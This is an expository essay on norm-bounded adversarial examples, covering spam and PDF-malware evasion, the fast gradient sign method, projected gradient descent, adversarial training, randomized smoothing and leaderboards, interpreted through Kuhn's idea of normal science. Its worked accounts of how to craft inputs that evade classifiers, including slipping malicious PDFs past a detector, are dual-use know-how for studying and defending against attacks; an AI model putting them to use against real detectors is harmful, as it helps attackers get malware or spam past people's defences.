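# The norm-bounded adversarial example as a local paradigm borrowed by AI safety research

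## Background: attacks inside a norm ball, and Kuhn's normal science

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. The best-known examples target image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. An attacker alters a correctly labelled photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the classifier gives the altered copy a different label. From about 2014, many researchers worked on a precise version of this problem in which the attacker may change the input by no more than a fixed distance. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that there would probably be more than 8,000 papers on adversarial robustness of every kind by 2024. Researchers working on the fixed-distance version shared a formula, a set of standard attacks and public leaderboards. Their work therefore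 resembles what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called normal science in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), research that takes its foundations for granted and solves puzzles within them. Some researchers in AI safety, a field without agreed foundations, later adopted the problem.

### The attacker's rules

The term "adversarial example" has a broad and a narrow use. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, prefer the broad one, which covers any input an adversary supplies to cause a mistake. A spam message written from scratch to get past a filter would qualify. In much of the literature, the term means an input made by slightly changing one that the model had classified correctly, which excludes the spam message because there was no original to change.

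Whether a defence works depends on the attacker, so evaluating one requires a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker may want any error or one in particular. A malware writer, for example, needs the detector to call a malicious program harmless and gains nothing from the opposite mistake. Limits on ability matter just as much, because an attacker free to do anything could swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog, and a classifier should then change its label. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

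Researchers usually assume the worst case, which is a white-box attack. The attacker knows the model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training, and can therefore calculate which way to change each part of the input to raise the model's error. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and look at the answers. The white-box assumption follows an old principle of cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. It also means that the defender commits to a model before the attacker studies it. An adaptive attack also exploits the details of the particular defence under test. Carlini and colleagues regard a test without an adaptive attack as nearly worthless, because researchers tuned the existing attacks against earlier defences, and those attacks may fail on a new one for accidental reasons.

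Researchers have used norms to limit how far the attacker may alter the input. An Lp norm measures the size of a change, and three are common. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared individual changes), and the L0 norm is the number of values changed. The norm ball around an input is the set of all inputs within a distance ε (epsilon), the attacker's budget, of that input under the chosen norm. Under the norm-bounded threat model, the attacker cannot choose the test input but may move it anywhere inside its norm ball.

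An example from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, shows how much the choice of norm matters. Each image is 32 pixels high and 32 wide, with a red, green and blue value for every pixel, making 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. These are stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. A common budget in the L-infinity norm is 8/255, which lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 of the 255 steps. The largest such change, measured in the L2 norm, moves all 3,072 values by the full amount and has a length of (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.74.

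Unlike that faint change, which is spread over the whole picture, turning a single pixel from black to white changes only three values, each by the full range. The L2 length of this change is √3, or about 1.73.

| Norm | All values moved by 8 steps | One pixel turned from black to white |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 3,072 | 3 |
| L2 | about 1.74 | about 1.73 |
| L-infinity | 8/255, about 0.03 | 1 |

The two changes are nearly the same size in L2. In L-infinity the second is about thirty times larger than the first, and in L0 it is a thousand times smaller. A model that withstood every change of L2 length 1.74 would also withstand every L-infinity change of 8/255, because the L2 ball contains the L-infinity ball. The reverse does not hold, because the one-pixel change lies inside the L2 ball but far outside the L-infinity ball.

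All of this assumes, as Carlini and colleagues state explicitly, that a small enough change does not alter the input's true class. If that holds, the original label is correct for every point in the ball, and nobody has to look at the altered images to score the model's answers. Much of the convenience of the norm-bounded threat model comes from this.

### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. The corresponding figure under attack ought to be the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly everywhere inside the norm ball:

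R(ε) = (1/n) × Σᵢ min c(x′, yᵢ), with the minimum taken over all x′ such that ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here n is the number of test inputs, and Σᵢ sums over them. The i-th input is xᵢ, and its correct class is yᵢ. The symbol x′ stands for an altered version of xᵢ, and ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ₚ is the size of the alteration in the chosen norm. This size must not exceed the budget ε. The function c(x′, yᵢ) equals 1 if the model puts x′ in class yᵢ and 0 if it does not. Because each term is a minimum over the ball, one wrong answer anywhere in the ball makes that term 0. The ball includes the unaltered input, so R(ε) cannot exceed clean accuracy.

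In practice, nobody can calculate this number for a large network by checking every case. Even with whole-number pixel values, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 permitted settings under a budget of 8/255 (eight steps up, eight down, or no change), so a single image can have up to 17^3,072 versions, a number with 3,780 digits. Random sampling is a poor substitute because it can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

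So researchers run attacks, which are directed searches for a failure, and count the survivors. Robust accuracy, as papers report it, is the share of test inputs still classified correctly after the strongest attack tried inside the norm ball:

robust accuracy = (1/n) × Σᵢ c(A(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where A(xᵢ) is the altered input that the attack produces from xᵢ. That input is only one point in the ball, and the model may fail at another point that the attack missed. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, R(ε). It also depends on when someone measured it. Suppose that a model classifies 9,500 of 10,000 test images correctly and that 5,000 of them survive the best attack available. Its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy 50%. If a better attack the following year leaves 4,500 survivors, robust accuracy falls to 45%, although the model has not changed at all.

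Defences fall broadly into two families. Adversarial training trains a model on attacked inputs in the hope that it learns to classify them correctly, and further attacks then test whether it has. A certified defence proves, for a given input, that no change inside the norm ball alters the model's answer. Mangal and colleagues call a model with this property at an input "locally robust" there. A model that labels every picture "cat" is locally robust everywhere, so the useful measure is the share of inputs on which the answer is both correct and provably stable. That share is a lower bound on the true figure. If a certifier could prove stability for 3,000 correctly classified images out of the 10,000 in the example, the true figure would lie somewhere between 30% and 45%. The gap can be wide because deciding every input exactly is computationally very hard (the problem is NP-complete), and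 most practical certifiers leave some inputs undecided.

### Kuhn's vocabulary

For Kuhn, normal science is research built on past achievements that a scientific community accepts, for a time, as the foundation for further work. He called such an achievement a paradigm if it was novel enough to draw a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches and also left them many problems to solve. One of his examples is the study of electricity, which was "pre-paradigm" in the first half of the eighteenth century. There were almost as many views of what electricity was as there were important experimenters, and each school built its theory around the effects that suited it. Most of them came to accept Benjamin Franklin's theory, largely because it explained the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, although the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies remained a difficulty.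 Electricians could then stop arguing about first principles, and they increasingly wrote short articles for one another instead of books for the educated public.

Normal science consists mainly of solving puzzles. As with a jigsaw, the solver can rely on there being a solution, and rules govern what counts as a solution and how to reach it. Scientists therefore blame a failure on the solver rather than the rules. For sixty years after Newton's first computation, calculations from his theory gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravitation, but most kept the law and continued working on the problem. In 1750, Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics.

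Kuhn's definition of a puzzle does not depend on the problem's importance. He wrote that curing cancer or designing a lasting peace may not be a puzzle at all, because it may have no solution. He added that a paradigm can cut a community off from socially important problems that the community cannot restate in the terms its tools allow. He thought this focus on soluble problems was one reason normal science seems to progress so fast.

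An anomaly is a result that violates the expectations set by the paradigm. Researchers eventually resolve most anomalies or set them aside. A crisis is the loss of confidence that follows when anomalies pile up or when one becomes impossible to put off. Chemists had long known that some metals gain weight when roasted, which was hard to reconcile with the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. The fact became pressing only in the eighteenth century, once chemists routinely weighed their materials and captured the gases. They responded with so many versions of the theory that it grew hard to say what the theory was. Even then, on Kuhn's account, scientists give up a paradigm only when they have another to replace it.

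### How small a paradigm can be

Critics complained that the book used "paradigm" for too many things, and in a 1969 postscript Kuhn separated two senses. In the wide sense, a paradigm is everything the members of a research community share, including their laws, favoured models and analogies, standards of good work, and the solved problems from which they learned. The narrow sense, which he considered deeper, covers only those solved problems, which he renamed exemplars. Researchers copy an exemplar when they tackle new problems, and they can do so without being able to state a rule for it. For example, Galileo studied balls rolling down one slope and up another. Christiaan Huygens then solved the swing of a solid pendulum by treating it as a collection of Galileo's idealised pendulums, and Daniel Bernoulli worked out the speed of water leaving a tank by treating the water as a pendulum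 of Huygens's kind.

In the postscript, Kuhn also wrote that a paradigm belongs first to a group of practitioners, not to a subject matter, and that these groups could be small. He expected a close study of conferences, draft papers and citations to reveal groups of "perhaps one hundred members", sometimes far fewer. A revolution might involve fewer than twenty-five people and go unnoticed by everyone else. He had made a similar point about quantum mechanics in 1962. All physicists learn its laws, but physicists in different specialities learn different applications of them, so a change that overturns one speciality may leave its neighbours untouched.

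This is why it makes sense to speak of a local paradigm, meaning a paradigm held by one speciality in a field that has no common one. The term extends Kuhn's concept to a different kind of group. The small groups he had in mind mostly belonged to mature sciences, whose members had worked through the same elementary problems before they specialised. He did allow in the postscript that the rival schools of a pre-paradigm period have paradigms too, though not yet the kind that reliably yields soluble puzzles. But those schools were competing to explain the same phenomena, whereas a speciality with a local paradigm may be the only group working on its subject, while the rest of the field works on other problems and shares neither its exemplars nor its standards.

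Researchers often call AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend, preparadigmatic, meaning that the field has not agreed on which problems are fundamental or what would count as progress on them. But one small part of safety research did have a paradigm, which it took from machine learning.

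## How the norm ball became the standard problem

### Spam filters and malware detectors

Spammers were defeating machine-learning classifiers about ten years before the norm-bounded problem took shape. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the first research on the subject to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, soon followed by Lowd and Meek, studied linear spam filters. A linear filter gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is too high. A spammer can therefore lower the total by misspelling words with high weights and adding words that mostly occur in legitimate mail. A few such changes were enough to get a message through, and people could still read it.

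In 2005, spammers began putting their text inside attached images, where text filters could not read it. Filter makers responded with software that recognised known spam images or extracted their text, and spammers then covered the images with random noise to defeat that software. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues asked whether machine learning was suitable for settings with an adversary. Biggio and Roli report that Barreno's group sorted attacks into those that tamper with the training data and those that only alter the inputs to a finished model. Researchers call the second kind evasion, and it includes adversarial examples.

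Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, gave evasion a mathematical form close to the later norm-bounded one. A detector gives each file a score and blocks the file if the score is positive. The attacker starts from a malicious file x⁰ and looks for the altered file x with the lowest score:

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

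Here g(x) is the detector's score, d measures the distance between the two files, and d_max is the most the attacker can change. Biggio and colleagues held that the right distance depends on the application, because it should reflect the attacker's effort or cost in making the changes. A spammer, for instance, can alter only so many words before the message stops making sense.

Their main test was on malware hidden in PDF files. The detector counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file's internal structure. An attacker can easily insert objects into a PDF but cannot easily remove them without corrupting the file. Biggio and colleagues therefore let their simulated attacker only raise the counts, and they measured distance by the total number of keywords added. This total is an L1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

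The attack followed the gradient, the list of slopes showing how the score responds to a small change in each feature. It repeatedly moved the file a short way in the direction that lowered the score fastest, and put it back on the boundary of the permitted region whenever it went beyond d_max. Adding five to ten keywords almost always got a file past a linear classifier. Neural networks seemed much more robust at first only because their score was nearly flat around most of the malicious files, which left the attack with no slope to follow. An extra term that pulled the file towards known legitimate ones gave the attack a direction to move in.

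In this experiment, both the budget and the permitted changes came from what a malware writer can do to a PDF. Biggio and colleagues also attacked a handwritten-digit classifier and made it mistake a 3 for a 7, but they presented this as a "toy example" to show visually how the algorithm worked.

### A puzzle about neural networks

The research on images started from a different question. Biggio and Roli recount that Christian Szegedy and his co-workers wanted to interpret what deep neural networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network label it differently, expecting changes to the background or the object's shape. But Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that people could hardly see the changes. They named the altered images "adversarial examples".

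Their search took the following form:

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The image x has m pixel values, r is the change to it, and f is the classifier. The first condition requires f to give the altered image a chosen label l, and the second keeps every pixel value within its valid range. This problem is hard to solve exactly when f is a neural network, so Szegedy and colleagues instead minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for the label l. The loss falls as the network gives l a higher probability. They adjusted the weighting to find a small change that produced the label.

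The method worked on every network and image tested. It made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich". The typical change to a pixel value, averaged over 64 examples, was about 0.0065, or less than two steps on a 255-step scale.

They had expected the details of these changes to be accidents of each network's training. To check, they split MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. They then altered test images to fool the first network. The second network got only 5.9% of these images wrong, but its error rate rose to 43% when they enlarged the changes to a typical size of 0.1 per pixel. Random noise of the same size caused an error rate of only 2.7%. Attacks made for one model can therefore transfer to another.

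These results were puzzling because the networks did very well on ordinary test images, and computer vision researchers generally assumed that a good classifier would give the same answer for an image and its near neighbours. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely improbable and yet lie close to almost every image, much as the rational numbers are dense among the reals. They admitted that they did not deeply understand how often such examples occur. Their paper describes no attacker and makes no claim about security. They used the L2 norm to define "nearby" when studying how smoothly a network behaves, whereas the distance in the PDF experiment represented the work an attacker would have to do.

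Biggio and Roli trace a later confusion to this difference. Researchers who wanted to evaluate security often kept the requirement that an adversarial example be as close as possible to the original. But an attacker who can change an input up to a certain limit has no reason to stop at the first misclassification. Biggio and colleagues had already argued that such an attacker would, within that limit, make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer, since a defender can easily block an input that only just crosses the decision threshold.

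### The fast gradient sign method

The search used by Szegedy and colleagues was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single calculation and used the L-infinity norm to limit the size of the change. They chose this norm because digital images have limited precision. A camera that stores each value in 255 steps discards any difference smaller than one step, so a classifier should not change its answer when every value has changed by less than that. The L-infinity norm suits this argument because it measures the largest change to any value, however many values change.

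They derived the method from a linear model. Such a model multiplies each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results to give a score, Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ. If the attacker adds a change ηᵢ to each value, the score changes by Σᵢ wᵢηᵢ. Each ηᵢ must lie between −ε and ε. The attacker can choose each one separately, and the largest possible value of wᵢηᵢ is ε|wᵢ|. To reach it, the attacker raises the input value by ε where the weight is positive and lowers it by ε where the weight is negative:

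ηᵢ = ε × sign(wᵢ)

largest change in score = ε × Σᵢ |wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁

An attacker with an L-infinity budget can change a linear model's output by at most the budget times the L1 norm of the weights.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If every weight has size 0.01, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can shift the score by (8/255) × 3,072 × 0.01, or about 0.96. If every value instead moved up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the effects would cancel out, and the shift would average zero with a standard deviation of (8/255) × 0.01 × √3072, or about 0.017. Suppose the model answers "cat" when the score is positive, and a picture scores 0.6. The attack lowers the score to about −0.36 and changes the answer. A random change of the same size would have to be about 35 standard deviations from its average to do the same.

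The gap between the worst-case shift and the random shift grows with the size of the image. The worst-case shift is proportional to the number of values, while the standard deviation of the random shift is proportional only to its square root. Quadrupling the number of values would quadruple the first but only double the second. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that many tiny changes can add up to a large one in any linear model with enough inputs, so the complexity of neural networks was not needed to explain adversarial examples.

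Neural networks are not linear, but over a short distance the loss may behave almost as if it were. Write J(θ, x, y) for the loss of a network with parameters θ on an image x whose correct class is y. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value, and these slopes play the part of the weights. The attack, called the fast gradient sign method, is then:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

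A computer can obtain all the slopes in one backward pass through the network, as it does in ordinary training. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the method to MNIST with a budget of 0.25, and a network that normally made very few mistakes misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. A budget of 0.25 is about 64 of the 255 steps, far more than the argument from camera precision would allow. Goodfellow and colleagues instead defended it by saying that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or blank and that people can easily read the altered digits.

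Because the attack took so little computation, training on its results became practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an objective that gave equal weight to the loss on each original image and the loss on its attacked copy. They recomputed the attacks throughout training to target the current version of the network. Its error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size gave almost no protection, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. The aim was still partly to improve ordinary accuracy. The best version of the network averaged 0.78% errors on unaltered digits, which was then among the best results for methods that ignored the layout of the pixels.

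Later evidence counted against the linear explanation. Many modern networks consist of many linear pieces joined together, so researchers can check whether an image and its attacked copy lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that the networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The same paper attributes the popularity of the explanation to the success of the attack. But the attack only needs the slopes to point towards a higher loss, which can be true even where the loss is far from linear, so researchers could keep using the method whether or not they accepted the theory behind it.

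### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

By 2017, researchers had proposed many attacks and many defences, and it was often unclear what a given defence protected against. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put both sides of the subject into one formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

L is the loss, δ is the attacker's change to the image, S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and E is the average over images and their correct labels. In the inner part, the attacker, who knows the model, picks the permitted change with the highest loss. In the outer part, the defender picks the parameters that minimize the average of this worst-case loss. If the defender could bring that average close enough to zero, hardly any permitted change would fool the model, whatever method the attacker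 used to find one.

Mądry and colleagues traced the formula to the statistician Abraham Wald's work of the 1930s and 1940s, and other researchers had already applied versions of it to neural networks. The formula does not specify S. Mądry and colleagues used the L-infinity ball to approximate the set of images that look the same to a person, and they named better measures of visual similarity as an important subject for future work. Their paper opens with self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection, which gave a security motive to a problem that Szegedy and colleagues had raised as a puzzle about neural networks.

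For a linear model with two classes, the fast gradient sign method solves the inner problem exactly. For a neural network it can fall well short, because the slopes at the original image may be a poor guide to the slopes at the edge of the ball. Projected gradient descent takes several short steps instead and recalculates the slopes before each one:

1. Start at a random point in the norm ball around the image.
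2. Calculate the slope of the loss with respect to every pixel value at the current point.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Put any value that has left the ball back on its boundary. In the L-infinity norm, this means limiting each value to within ε of the original.
5. Repeat from the second step a set number of times.

In symbols, each round computes

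xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α × sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

where xᵗ is the image after t steps and Π is the projection back into the ball. Suppose that a pixel value starts at 100, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. The value may range from 92 to 108. If the random starting point is 105 and the slope stays positive, the value goes to 107 and then to 109, which the projection reduces to 108. It remains there until the slope changes sign. (The attack climbs the loss, but the name speaks of descent because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.) Biggio and Roli point out that attacks with projected gradients were in use before 2014, and the PDF attack was one of them.

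The loss surface of a network has many separate peaks, and a gradient-based attack may stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this mattered by running the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different places, but the final losses for each image were very similar. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher peaks. They had experimental evidence for this but no proof, and they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist.

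Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues practised it, alternates between the two parts of the formula. For each batch of training images, the program attacks every image with projected gradient descent, using the network's current parameters, and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images. With seven attack steps per image, each adjustment takes roughly eight times as much computation as in ordinary training.

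This procedure does not obviously lower the worst-case loss, since changing the parameters also changes which attack is the worst. By Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, an adjustment that lowers the loss at the attack found also lowers the worst-case loss, provided that attack is the true maximum and the loss is smooth enough. Neither condition holds for these networks, because the attack only approximates the maximum and the loss has kinks. Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the loss under attack fell steadily during training. Adversarial training therefore solves the min-max problem only approximately.

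They also found that the method needed both a strong attack and a large network. Networks trained on the fast gradient sign method with a large budget resisted that attack but not projected gradient descent. Small networks trained on the stronger attack sometimes assigned every image to the same class. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, their best network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for a network of the same design after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% against the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% against seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% against twenty. Because a stronger attack can lower the figure further, a measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound.

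### Certification by adding noise

Later attacks broke many of the defences that had withstood earlier ones, which made proofs more attractive. The early certified defences mostly analysed the network itself, for instance by calculating layer by layer how far the outputs could move when the input moved within the ball. For large networks, these calculations gave bounds that were too loose or required too much computation. Randomized smoothing avoids them by treating the network as a black box. Lecuyer and colleagues first proved a guarantee for the method, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) established the largest guarantee that this kind of argument can give.

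The method builds a new classifier g out of an existing one, f. To classify an image, g adds random noise to many copies of it, passes them all to f and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian, meaning that every pixel value receives an independent random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B the probability of the second most common one. Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer of g stays the same for every change with an L2 length below

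R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 90% of the area under the curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ is 0.5 and f classifies 90% of the noisy copies as "cat" and the other 10% as "dog", then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. If f classified 99% as "cat" and 1% as "dog", the radius would be about 1.16.

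The proof concerns the cloud of noisy copies around the image. When the attacker moves the image, the cloud moves with it, and some copies that f labelled "cat" may now fall where f labels them "dog". Cohen and colleagues considered every classifier f that labels 90% of the original cloud "cat". The one that loses the most "cat" labels after the move separates the two labels by a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the move. In the example, this boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations from the original image, or 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. If the attacker moves the image 0.3 towards it, the share of "cat" labels falls to about 75%. At 0.64, the centre of the cloud is on the boundary and the share is exactly half. Any smaller move leaves "cat" in the majority, and since this is the worst case, the same is true for every other such f.

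Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label, then 100,000 more to find a lower bound for its probability. They set the bound so that the procedure had at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies are labeled "cat", the bound is a little below 90% and the certified radius drops from 0.64 to about 0.63. Sampling also limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label.

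More noise gives larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy images to reduce this effect. They tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that other certified defences had been unable to handle. With σ at 0.25, the smoothed classifier was correct on 67% of the images, and both correct and provably stable within a radius of 0.5 on 49%. With σ at 1, it was correct on 44%, and both correct and provably stable within a radius of 3 on 12%. Certifying a single image took 110 seconds.

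A radius of 0.5 is small for an ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. An attacker who spread a change of this length evenly could move each value by only about a third of one step out of 255. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 would allow changes with an L2 length of up to about 12. Cohen and colleagues also proved that if one knows nothing about f except the two probabilities, the region that Gaussian noise can certify is exactly an L2 ball, so the shape of the attacker's limit followed from the mathematics of the noise.

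### Shared attacks and leaderboards

Mądry and colleagues published the code for their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in 2017 and invited other researchers to attack them in two public challenges. They hoped to measure the networks' robustness more accurately and perhaps prompt new attacks. All participants attacked the same models under the same norm and with the same budget.

Software libraries made the standard attacks available to people who had not developed them. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes a version of CleverHans, one of the first such libraries, that let researchers run the fast gradient sign method with a single function call. They could set the budget ε and choose whether to keep the altered values within their valid range.

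Researchers could still misuse attacks that were readily available. Projected gradient descent needs a step size and a number of steps, and a poor choice can make a weak defence look strong. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new model. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. One of these uses the ordinary training loss, whose gradients can shrink almost to zero when a network is extremely confident. The other uses a loss built from ratios between the network's class scores, so a defender cannot weaken the attack by multiplying all the scores by a large number. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses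 no gradients, so it can succeed where a defence has made them useless. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly after all four attacks.

RobustBench, which Croce, Hein and other researchers launched later in 2020, used AutoAttack to rank published models on a public leaderboard. Each ranking fixed the data, the norm and the budget, for example CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 or an L2 budget of 0.5. A model qualified only if its gradients with respect to the input were generally non-zero, it always gave the same output for the same input, and it ran no optimisation procedure while classifying an image. Models that violate these conditions can defeat a standard attack without being robust, because the gradients the attack relies on are mostly zero, random or very slow to calculate.

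The conditions were a response to Carlini and colleagues' point that a fixed set of attacks is a poor test of a defence designed after it. RobustBench left out the kinds of model on which its fixed attacks were least reliable, and it accepted lower robustness figures from anyone who found a better attack on a listed model. The rule against random outputs also excluded randomized smoothing in its usual form, since a smoothed classifier draws new noise for every prediction.

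## Whether the research was normal science in Kuhn's sense

Researchers on adversarial examples do not seem to have described their field in Kuhn's terms, so calling it normal science is an interpretation of their work. Writers in other specialities have applied his terms to their own fields. *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (2025) treats a period of crowdsourcing research as normal science. *A paradigm shift, or a paradigm adjustment?* (2021) applies Kuhn's scheme to a dispute over how plants of the olive family reproduce, and calls the theory that had guided that speciality since 1930 a "local paradigm".

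*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) argues that progress of the normal-science type occurs at every scale, from solving a local problem to science as a whole. If so, almost any active group of specialists would loosely resemble normal science, and calling this research normal science is informative only if it meets Kuhn's more specific criteria.

### A model solution and shared instruments

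Kuhn compared a paradigm to a court decision that later judges apply to new cases. Researchers applied the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues in much the same way. The formula left open which changes the attacker may make, so they could choose a different norm, budget or dataset and follow the same steps. They attacked each image with projected gradient descent, trained on the results and reported the accuracy under attack.

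The choice of norms took longer to settle. In *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, Carlini (2022) looks back on an attack paper he had published with his doctoral adviser five years earlier. He recalls that some earlier papers never defined a "close" image, while others used unusual distance functions. He also recalls that attackers tended to invent elaborate rules for choosing which pixels to change. Their paper offered attacks based on gradient descent for all the common norms, and he believes it did much to make norms "the canonical way we construct attacks". Minor conventions also became standard, such as whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255.

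By 2018, the rules were uniform enough for Gilmer and colleagues to infer a single set from well over fifty papers. In *Position* (2024), Dai, Xiang and colleagues still described defence research as concentrating on one type of attack at a time, such as changes bounded in the L2 or L-infinity norm.

An undated forum post, *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, suggests that the problem spread because one short equation defines it and people can work on it without knowing anything about an application. This is a guess, but a plausible one. To attack the PDF detector, Biggio and colleagues had to know which objects an attacker can insert into a file without corrupting it, whereas a researcher attacking a CIFAR-10 classifier in the L-infinity norm needs only the images, the model and a value for ε.

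Researchers also shared instruments, namely standard attacks and the software that ran them. Kuhn thought that scientists commit themselves to instruments as firmly as to theories, and that this can mislead them. In the 1770s, Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier both tested the gas now called oxygen by a standard method, mixing two volumes of it with one of nitric oxide over water and measuring what was left. Chemists knew from experience that ordinary air left one volume and any other known gas left more. Oxygen also left about one volume, so both men took it for a form of air. Priestley tried other proportions only much later, and got a different result.

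Standard attacks can mislead in a similar way. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) ran 102 attacks on nine networks and scored each attack by how close it came to the best result from all of them combined. On CIFAR-10, the self-adjusting version of projected gradient descent used in AutoAttack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, because of details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss function. A researcher who relied on the second library could easily mistake a weak model for a strong one.

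### A puzzle made by changing the norm

The formula could supply new puzzles even where nobody had seen an attack. Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models*, began with the general definition of an Lp norm:

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here δᵢ is the change to the i-th pixel value. Other researchers had studied p = 1, p = 2 and the limiting cases of L0 and L-infinity at length, but had hardly considered p between 0 and 1. These fractional cases are not strictly norms, because going from one image to another through a third can be shorter than going directly. Levine and Feizi built a certified defence for them. They acknowledged that attacks based on fractional norms "have yet to emerge in practice", but pointed out that a recent optimisation algorithm might produce some. They also described fractional norms as softer versions of L0, which might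 suit certain attacks on physical objects.

A fractional norm softens L0 by giving small changes less weight than large ones. In L0, each changed value adds 1 to the attacker's total, however small the change. In a fractional norm, a change of size δ adds δᵖ. If p is 1/3, moving a value across its whole range still adds 1, while moving it by one step out of 255 adds (1/255)^(1/3), or about 0.16. An attacker limited to a total of 9 could therefore make nine full changes or 57 one-step changes.

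The defence hides small differences from the classifier. It randomly cuts the range of each pixel value into bins and gives the classifier only the ends of the bin that contains the value. If an attacker changes the value, the classifier's input changes only when a cut falls between the old value and the new one. When all the bins have the same width, the probability of this is proportional to the size of the change, δ, up to the width of a bin. That suits the L1 norm, for which Levine and Feizi had already used the method in 2021. To adapt it, they mixed bins of different widths in proportions chosen so that the probability was at most δᵖ/α, where α is a constant set by the designer.

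The guarantee follows by adding up these probabilities. The chance that the classifier can detect any change to the image is at most (Σᵢ |δᵢ|ᵖ)/α. The final score for each class is an average over many ways of cutting the bins, on a scale from 0 to 1, so no score can move by more than this amount. In the worst case the leading class falls by the full amount and the runner-up rises by the same. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

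Σᵢ |δᵢ|ᵖ < α × (lead of the top class) / 2

Suppose α is 18, the largest value in their main experiments, and "cat" leads by 0.9. The right-hand side is then 8.1, so an attacker could push any eight of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values from one extreme to the other and the answer would still be "cat". If p is 1/3, the certified radius is 8.1³, or about 531. The largest possible lead, 1, would give a radius of only 9³, or 729.

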